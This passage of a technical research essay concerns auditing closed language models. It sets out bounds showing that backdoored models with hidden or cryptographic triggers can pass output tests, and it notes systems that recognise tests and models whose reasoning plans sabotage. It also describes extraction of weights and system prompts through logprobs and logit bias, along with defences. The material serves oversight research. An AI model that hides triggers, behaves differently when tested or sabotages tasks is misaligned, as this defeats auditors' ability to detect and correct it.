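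$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

Suppose the condition holds for one test prompt in 100,000 but 10% of prompts in use, and the unsafe model always misbehaves when it holds. After 10,000 test prompts, there is still a 90% chance that the tester has never met the condition, and the bound is 2.3 percentage points. (It could be twice as large, because when the test results are identical, the best compromise between a risk of 0% and one of 10% is off by 5 points either way.)

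The bound requires a large gap between testing and use. If the auditor draws test prompts from real use, $\varepsilon$ equals $\delta$. In that case, if 10% of users' prompts meet the condition, 30 test prompts have a 96% chance of including at least one that meets it. The bound also assumes that the two models behave identically whenever the condition is absent.

An adaptive tester can choose each prompt after seeing the earlier answers. To rule out any benefit from clever choices, Srivastava considers a model for which a random rule marks each possible prompt as a trigger with probability $\varepsilon$. Every new prompt is then equally likely to be a trigger, and the error is at least

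$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon).$$

This is a far weaker result, because it depends on $\varepsilon$, not $\delta$. The random rule makes triggers as rare in real use, on average, as in the test. With the numbers above, the bound is about two in a million. The result shows that clever questioning can miss a very rare failure, but not that it would miss one that affects 10% of users. An adaptive tester who thought to try bank names could find the planted bugs quickly.

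*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the two-model argument to systems that adapt to being tested. Adding more prompts that such a system recognises as tests doesn't show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) extends the argument to later training. Two models with different weights can give identical answers to every possible prompt, yet a single training step on harmless data can make one of them misbehave. Even unlimited questioning before the update can't rule this out.

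### Triggers that nobody can guess

Someone who plants a backdoor can make its trigger hard to find. Suppose the trigger is a random 20-bit code. There are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible codes, so a tester who guesses at random needs about a million tries on average. By the rule of three, the tester needs about three million for a 95% chance of success. These figures assume the tester knows the code's format and where to put it in the prompt. Each additional bit doubles the number of tries, so a 40-bit code takes about a trillion on average.

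A fixed code stops being secret once someone else sees it in use, so digital signatures are safer for the attacker. A signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given message, but that anyone with the matching public key can check. According to *LoRo-Mark* (2026), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 how to build a signature check into a classifier, which behaves normally unless its input carries a valid signature. The attacker can sign every new input, so the backdoor still works after a defender blocks one trigger.

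In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) lists the signature design as undetectable to someone who sees only outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues also built a backdoor for a simple type of model by tampering with the random numbers used in training, and that backdoor is undetectable even to someone who can read the weights. Both guarantees depend on the same kind of cryptographic assumptions as undetectable watermarks.

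Srivastava uses a similar idea to prove that a condition can be present in every real use while no efficient tester can find it. Each input has two parts, $x$ and $\pi$, and the model misbehaves when $f(\pi) = x$ for a secret function $f$. The people who deploy the model have a trapdoor, extra information that lets them find a matching $\pi$ for any $x$. The proof fails if the tester can compute $f$, because the tester could then pick any $\pi$, calculate $x = f(\pi)$, and have a working trigger. A secure signature scheme avoids this weakness because knowing how to check signatures doesn't help anyone forge one.

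### How far the worst cases apply

These constructions show that some dangerous models would pass any test of their outputs, but, as Srivastava acknowledges, not that ordinary training produces such models. A cryptographic backdoor also needs someone to supply the trigger in real use, so it represents what a malicious developer might do better than it represents a goal that a model picks up by accident.

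Kaneko proves a limit on what an attacker can plant through training data. Suppose the attacker labels examples by whether they meet a secret condition, and ordinary training on them produces a model that recognises the condition in new inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples could learn the condition by running the same training procedure. So if no efficient procedure can learn the condition from labelled examples, the attacker can't plant it by training a model on them.

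In Kaneko's experiments, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers. When the secret condition depended on the number at one position, the attacker's models recognised it in 86% to 94% of new cases and the defender's in 85% to 93%. When the condition depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sets of models stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The attacker's models had memorised many of the training examples but had not learned the rule.

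The proof covers only conditions that reach the model through labels, so an attacker who writes the weights directly can avoid it. It also assumes the defender has labelled triggers, which an auditor with a clean sample doesn't have. Kaneko tried to get them with an existing tool that uses the model's weights to search for likely triggers. When a trigger consisted of several strings that all had to appear, the tool found good enough examples for up to eight strings but mostly failed at ten. The tool also had to be told which bad output to look for. A condition that is easy to learn from examples can therefore still be hard to find without them.

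However, real goals may leave traces in ordinary answers, as some traits do when they spread through unrelated outputs. The two models in the argument would then differ even outside the hidden condition. If the unsafe one differed from a reference model by just one percentage point on some everyday choice, an auditor who knew which choice to measure could usually detect the difference with about 39,200 answers from each. But whether a trace appears depends on the behaviour. The student that Prasanna and colleagues trained on a backdoored model's answers did not acquire the backdoor, so a narrow trigger may leave little trace.

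With access to the model's internals, a probe on the activations might also detect that a prompt meets the hidden condition even when the answer looks normal. Srivastava shows how to correct for the probe's mistakes. If a probe correctly classifies 90% of the prompts that meet the condition and 90% of those that don't, and it flags 18% of prompts in real use, the true share of prompts that meet the condition is $(0.18 - 0.10)/0.80$, or 10%. The calculation works however rare the condition was among the prompts used to test the probe.

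It also assumes that the auditor has prompts from real use and a probe of known accuracy, and measuring that accuracy normally takes examples of the condition. With prompts from real use, the auditor could often find the problem from outputs alone, as in the 30-prompt example above. Srivastava also gives a sample size for estimating the total risk, but the correction for the probe's mistakes in that estimate is exact only in special cases. If 10% of prompts meet the condition and the true harm rate on those prompts is 100%, the corrected rate would be 56% with the probe just described.

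Internal access might make it possible to estimate the chance of a failure without finding an example. The Alignment Research Center's post *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit scrambled summary. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but treating the output as random gives its probability, 1 in $2^{256}$. With a good enough understanding of a model's internal calculations, researchers might be able to estimate the probability of a hidden trigger in a similar way.

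In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) studied models with one to four layers. They fitted a distribution to the final hidden states or logits from ordinary inputs and used it to estimate the probabilities of outputs too rare to observe. These estimates were better than those from direct sampling but worse than those from importance sampling, which has to find actual examples of the rare output. The rare outputs were single tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and none depended on a cryptographic trigger.

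## Deciding what an interface should expose

Many of the stronger auditing methods need logits, activations or weights, and for a closed model only the provider can grant that access. But data that helps an auditor also helps someone copying the model. If a provider returns the 20 largest logprobs for every token, a customer can use them to detect an unannounced model change for a few cents a year. A competitor can use them to train a student model, which learns more from each answer than it would from the text alone. Anyone who obtains the logprobs from someone else's conversation can also try to reconstruct what that person wrote.

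The risk to private text depends on who receives the logprobs. People who call an API directly wrote most of the prompt, so the logprobs can reveal only what the provider added. The risk is greater when a company builds a product on the API and passes the logprobs on to its own users, because the context then includes the company's system prompt and perhaps its documents. The provider may not know that anyone else is receiving the logprobs.

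### What outputs have exposed so far

Five kinds of hidden information matter most to someone checking a model's alignment. Researchers have recovered only parts of this information from outputs, and often just something correlated with it.

| Hidden information | What outputs have exposed | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The output layer of two OpenAI models | Exact, up to an unknown linear transformation |
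| System prompt | Some of the wording | A guess, with a token F1 of 34% to 51% in the best tests |
| Reasoning | Its length, and a synthetic version of its content | The length is exact, but the content is only plausible |
| Safety training | Subjects and habits that set a model apart from an earlier version | Correlated with the training; does not recover the data or instructions |
| Earlier checkpoints | Whether a model descends from a known one | Strong statistical evidence of descent, but no weights |

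Token counts on the bill reveal the length of the hidden reasoning. Zhang and colleagues subtracted the visible tokens from the total OpenAI charged for GPT-5.4 mini and found that the hidden reasoning was typically about four times as long as the summary.

Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of recovering the output layer. Auditors would learn more from the safety training and the earlier checkpoints, but no known attack recovers either from outputs.

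### Restricting logit bias

The 2024 attacks all relied on logit bias, so the simplest defence is to remove it. An outsider then has to wait for obscure tokens to turn up by chance, as in NightVision, and gets a rough estimate of the hidden dimension instead of its exact value. But customers also lose a useful tool. Carlini and colleagues mention programs that use logit bias to keep a model's answer within a required format, and others that shift the logits to imitate fine-tuning.

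They suggest a block-list as a substitute, which would let users ban tokens but not promote them. They write that this would prevent their attack, but a block-list can still leak probabilities if the interface also returns logprobs. Banning token $t$ removes its probability and scales up all the others. If the top token's logprob moves from $y$ to $y'$, the banned token's probability was

$$p_t = 1 - e^{\,y-y'}.$$

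In the toy model with probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, banning the third token raises the first to 73.1%, and the formula then recovers the third token's original probability of 9.0%. This is the earlier formula for lowering a token's logit by 1, but with an unlimited penalty instead of 1. It is just as imprecise for very rare tokens, and it fails if the provider computes the logprobs before applying the ban.

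Even without logprobs, users can get a full ranking of tokens by banning them one after another. Finlayson and colleagues could approximate the output layer from such rankings. Capping the number of tokens users can ban would prevent this. OpenAI's logit bias accepted at most 300 tokens per request when Carlini and colleagues studied it. With the same cap on a block-list, users could rank only the top 301 tokens, fewer than the roughly 370 needed to distinguish the small model Pythia-70M from its sibling.

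A provider could also offer logit bias and logprobs but refuse requests that use both. Customers could still track logprobs and use logit bias to control format, since neither use needs both features. OpenAI did something similar in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining logprobs with "echo", a setting that had let them see logprobs for the prompt as well as the answer. Separating the two features makes the attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it. Carlini and colleagues estimate a tenfold increase, which would raise the cost of extracting the output layer of OpenAI's babbage model from 12 dollars to about 120.

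Subtracting the largest logit before adding any bias remedies the rounding leak that Chen and Gong found, and it affects users much less. In their controlled test, changing the logits' common level changed the token choice in 2,578 of 38,968 comparisons. Subtracting before adding the bias removed all of these differences, while subtracting afterward removed none. The remedy had almost no effect on ordinary use. The top token never changed under 9,216 random biases, though it did change in 369 of 3,168 cases where the researchers had chosen the bias to nearly tie two tokens. The remedy hides only the common level, so users can still recover the differences between logits.

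Carlini and colleagues also considered changing the model itself. They made GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 hidden dimensions instead of 768 by adding decoy directions to the output layer. These decoys would mislead an honest auditor as well as a thief. A more thorough change would split the output layer in two, with a nonlinear function in between. Their design needs at least 10 billion weights in the last matrix alone for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

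### Noise, limits and detection

Adding noise to the logits makes it harder to see where the singular values drop. If the noise is fresh in every reply, averaging 100 replies reduces it to a tenth. Needing 100 times as many replies would raise an auditor's cost for a year of hourly logprob tracking from 14 cents to 14 dollars, and a thief's cost for finding the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 from 800 dollars to 80,000.

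A provider could instead calculate the noise from the prompt with a secret key, so that the same prompt always gets the same noise and an attacker can't average it out by repeating a request. An auditor could still compare this week's logprobs for a prompt with last week's, because the noise would cancel. Customers who use logprobs to judge how confident the model is would get slightly wrong numbers. Carlini and colleagues report only preliminary experiments with noise, so nobody knows how well this would work in practice.

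Limiting $k$, the number of tokens the interface reports on, achieves little while users have logit bias, because they can use it to push any token into the top $k$. Without logit bias, a limit of 20 prevents the logit comparisons used in *Diff Mining*, which need the whole vocabulary, but users can still detect model changes cheaply. The limit also doesn't fully protect the input. In the picture experiment, 20 logits were enough to predict an object's colour better than chance.

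Rate limits work by slowing an attack. Carlini and colleagues' method needs at least as many logits for each prompt as the model has hidden dimensions. To hide any dimension up to 4,096, a provider could allow at most 819 logit-bias requests per prompt, which would reveal about 3,300 logits at four per request. But an attacker can open several accounts, so the provider would have to count requests across all accounts and keep a record of every customer's prompts. The limit also can't depend on the model's real dimension, or it would reveal that dimension.

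Google has tried a daily limit. In the forum thread *Get logprobs at output token level*, a user reported reaching the maximum number of logprob requests for the day after three calls, too few for an hourly check, which needs 24. A limit of 100 a day would allow the check. Under that limit, sending two million requests, the upper figure for finding the hidden dimension of OpenAI's ada, would take 55 years with one account but two days with 10,000. The protection therefore depends on how well the provider checks who its customers are.

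Providers can also look for suspicious patterns of requests, although Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers have often evaded such detectors. Auditors' requests look suspicious too, because few ordinary customers would, for example, send the letter "x" every hour. A detector that recognises auditors would also let a dishonest provider give them a better model than everyone else gets.

### Who still returns logprobs

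In July 2025, Google announced logprobs for Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud service (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). It suggested using them to classify text with a confidence score, complete text as a user types, and evaluate answers based on retrieved documents. Finlayson and colleagues overlooked Google when they called OpenAI the only major commercial provider that gave access to logprobs in a 2025 paper.

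Google later withdrew the feature from its newer models. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user whose classifier relied on logprobs reported that requests to two Gemini 3 models had started failing that day. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether the missing logprobs were a bug. The reply was that logprobs "are no longer returned for 3.X models" and that this was intended.

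| Models | Logprobs in late 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | OpenAI's guide |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning turned off | OpenAI's guide |
| Gemini 3 series | No | Reply on Google's forum |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, when J_Kvt tried it | User's report |

New customers can no longer count on the last row. In September 2026, Google limited the 2.5 models on its Gemini API to people who had already been using them. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* also lists a notice of 1 December that the models will be deprecated. The changelog entry for Gemini 4 Argon, released in October, doesn't mention logprobs. So the claim that OpenAI stood alone, which was wrong about Google in 2025, is much closer to the truth a year later. (It leaves out DeepSeek and hosts of open-weight models, some of which return up to 20 logprobs.)

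Reference pages can mislead an auditor planning a test. Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API* still lists logprob settings that the Gemini 3 models reject. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users reported getting the chosen token's logprob from several of OpenAI's GPT-5 models with reasoning off, but requesting two or more alternatives caused a server error on some of them.

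Users are also losing control over sampling. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore any temperature the user sets. This blocks B3IT, the cheapest auditing method for detecting changes from text, because it needs a low temperature. It also blocks NightVision, an attack that needs a high one.

### Copying through ordinary text

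None of these restrictions stops a competitor from training a student model on a model's answers, which takes only text and enough accounts to collect it. Zhang and colleagues report that in February 2026 Anthropic accused several competing labs of running large-scale distillation campaigns to collect training data from its reasoning models.

Commercial providers defend themselves mainly by hiding the reasoning, which is better training material than answers alone. OpenAI's *Create a model response* describes an option that returns the reasoning encrypted, so customers can send it back with their next request but cannot read it. However, Panfilov and colleagues reported that outsiders could expose encrypted traces, and Zhang and colleagues' inverter can generate substitute traces without access to the originals.

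In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a small Llama model scored 16.4% on competition mathematics after training on GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries, and 52.4% after training on synthetic reasoning reconstructed from those answers and summaries. Some of that gain came from DeepSeek-R1, because the model that reconstructed the reasoning had been trained on R1's openly published traces. Hiding the reasoning therefore still makes copying harder, particularly for someone who has no other strong model to learn from.

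Hiding the reasoning trace also makes auditing much harder. If a model's reasoning leads it to sabotage a task, the trace may contain the plan even though the answer looks normal. A summary may leave the plan out, and a reconstructed trace may contain a harmless plan that the model never had.

Logprobs make distillation more efficient, as in Prasanna and colleagues' experiments, but it is unclear how much a large distillation campaign would gain from them. Carlini and colleagues leave open whether stealing a layer is a greater threat than ordinary distillation.

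### Secrecy and outside checks

The best argument for secrecy is that a provider can't take back what it has released. Two years after the first inverter, PILS more than doubled the share of Llama-2 Chat prompts recovered exactly. Logprobs that seem harmless now may reveal a prompt once someone builds a better inverter, and by then they may be stored in thousands of log files. Providers also didn't expect logit bias to reveal their weights when they offered it.

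Copying also creates a safety risk, because OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misalignment while customers use it and couldn't do the same for a copy on someone else's machines. Zhang and colleagues note that full reasoning traces can contain private information and safety policies, and the policies could help people get around safeguards.

The argument for outside checks is that providers have an interest in the results. Gao and colleagues found endpoints that didn't match the models they advertised. Chauvin and colleagues asked providers about suspected changes, and none would give details. Even when an honest provider announces that it is switching models, a customer may miss the announcement. Since October 2026, for example, Google has automatically sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

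Restrictions also tend to hurt auditors more than well-funded competitors, who can pay for millions of ordinary answers. An auditor who loses access to logprobs has to rely on text-based tests that cost many times as much, especially if the temperature is fixed.

On present evidence, providers have good reason to prevent customers from combining logit bias with logprobs, because that combination exposed exact weights for a few dollars. They have less reason to withhold even a handful of logprobs to protect the weights, because without logit bias the best known attack is expensive and yields only a rough estimate of one dimension. Protecting private text is a better reason for caution, but mainly when someone other than the prompt's author sees the logprobs. Providers could address that case by making logprobs optional and forbidding business customers from passing them on.

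### Partial access

A provider could return the ranking of the top tokens without their probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues suggest a limit of one token per hidden dimension. For Olmo 3 8B, that would be 4,096 tokens, or about 9 kilobytes for each token in the answer. A provider could keep this manageable by returning the ranking for only one position.

Rankings would be useful for fewer tasks than logprobs are, because they don't include a measure of confidence. Checking a ranking also requires the model's output layer, so the provider of a closed model would have to give that layer to a trusted third party. The layer would have to be the exact version in use, because even storing the weights at lower precision changes the signature completely. Each check on Olmo 3 8B took two to three minutes with commercial software.

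A provider could also give logprobs only to approved auditors. The 2024 attack on OpenAI's models, which the company had approved, is a small precedent. The researchers deleted their data afterwards. One of them worked at OpenAI, so the audit was not fully independent. A provider that chooses its own auditors can also stop inviting critical ones, so a regulator or another outside body would be better placed to choose the auditors.

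An approved auditor would also need to know that the private interface runs the same model as the public one. The auditor could buy ordinary access under another name and use Model Equality Testing to compare text from the two interfaces. The test would detect a substituted model but could miss a small change in the weights.

For finding concealed goals, access to earlier checkpoints may be the most useful thing a provider could share, because comparing logits and questioning a student both require one. The provider could offer this access without releasing any weights. It could run the checkpoint and the current model on the auditor's text and return only the 100 tokens that rose most often. It could also train a student on its own machines and let the auditor question it there. If the checkpoint is a base model, its lack of safety training is another reason to keep it on the provider's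 machines.

The auditor would still have to trust that the checkpoint is what the provider claims. If the provider disclosed part of its training order, the auditor could test whether the public model descends from the same training run. But that test can't show when a concealed goal appeared. If the checkpoint already had the goal, subtracting the checkpoint's logits would remove the evidence along with everything else the two models share. The auditor would therefore want several checkpoints, including one from before any training on conversations.
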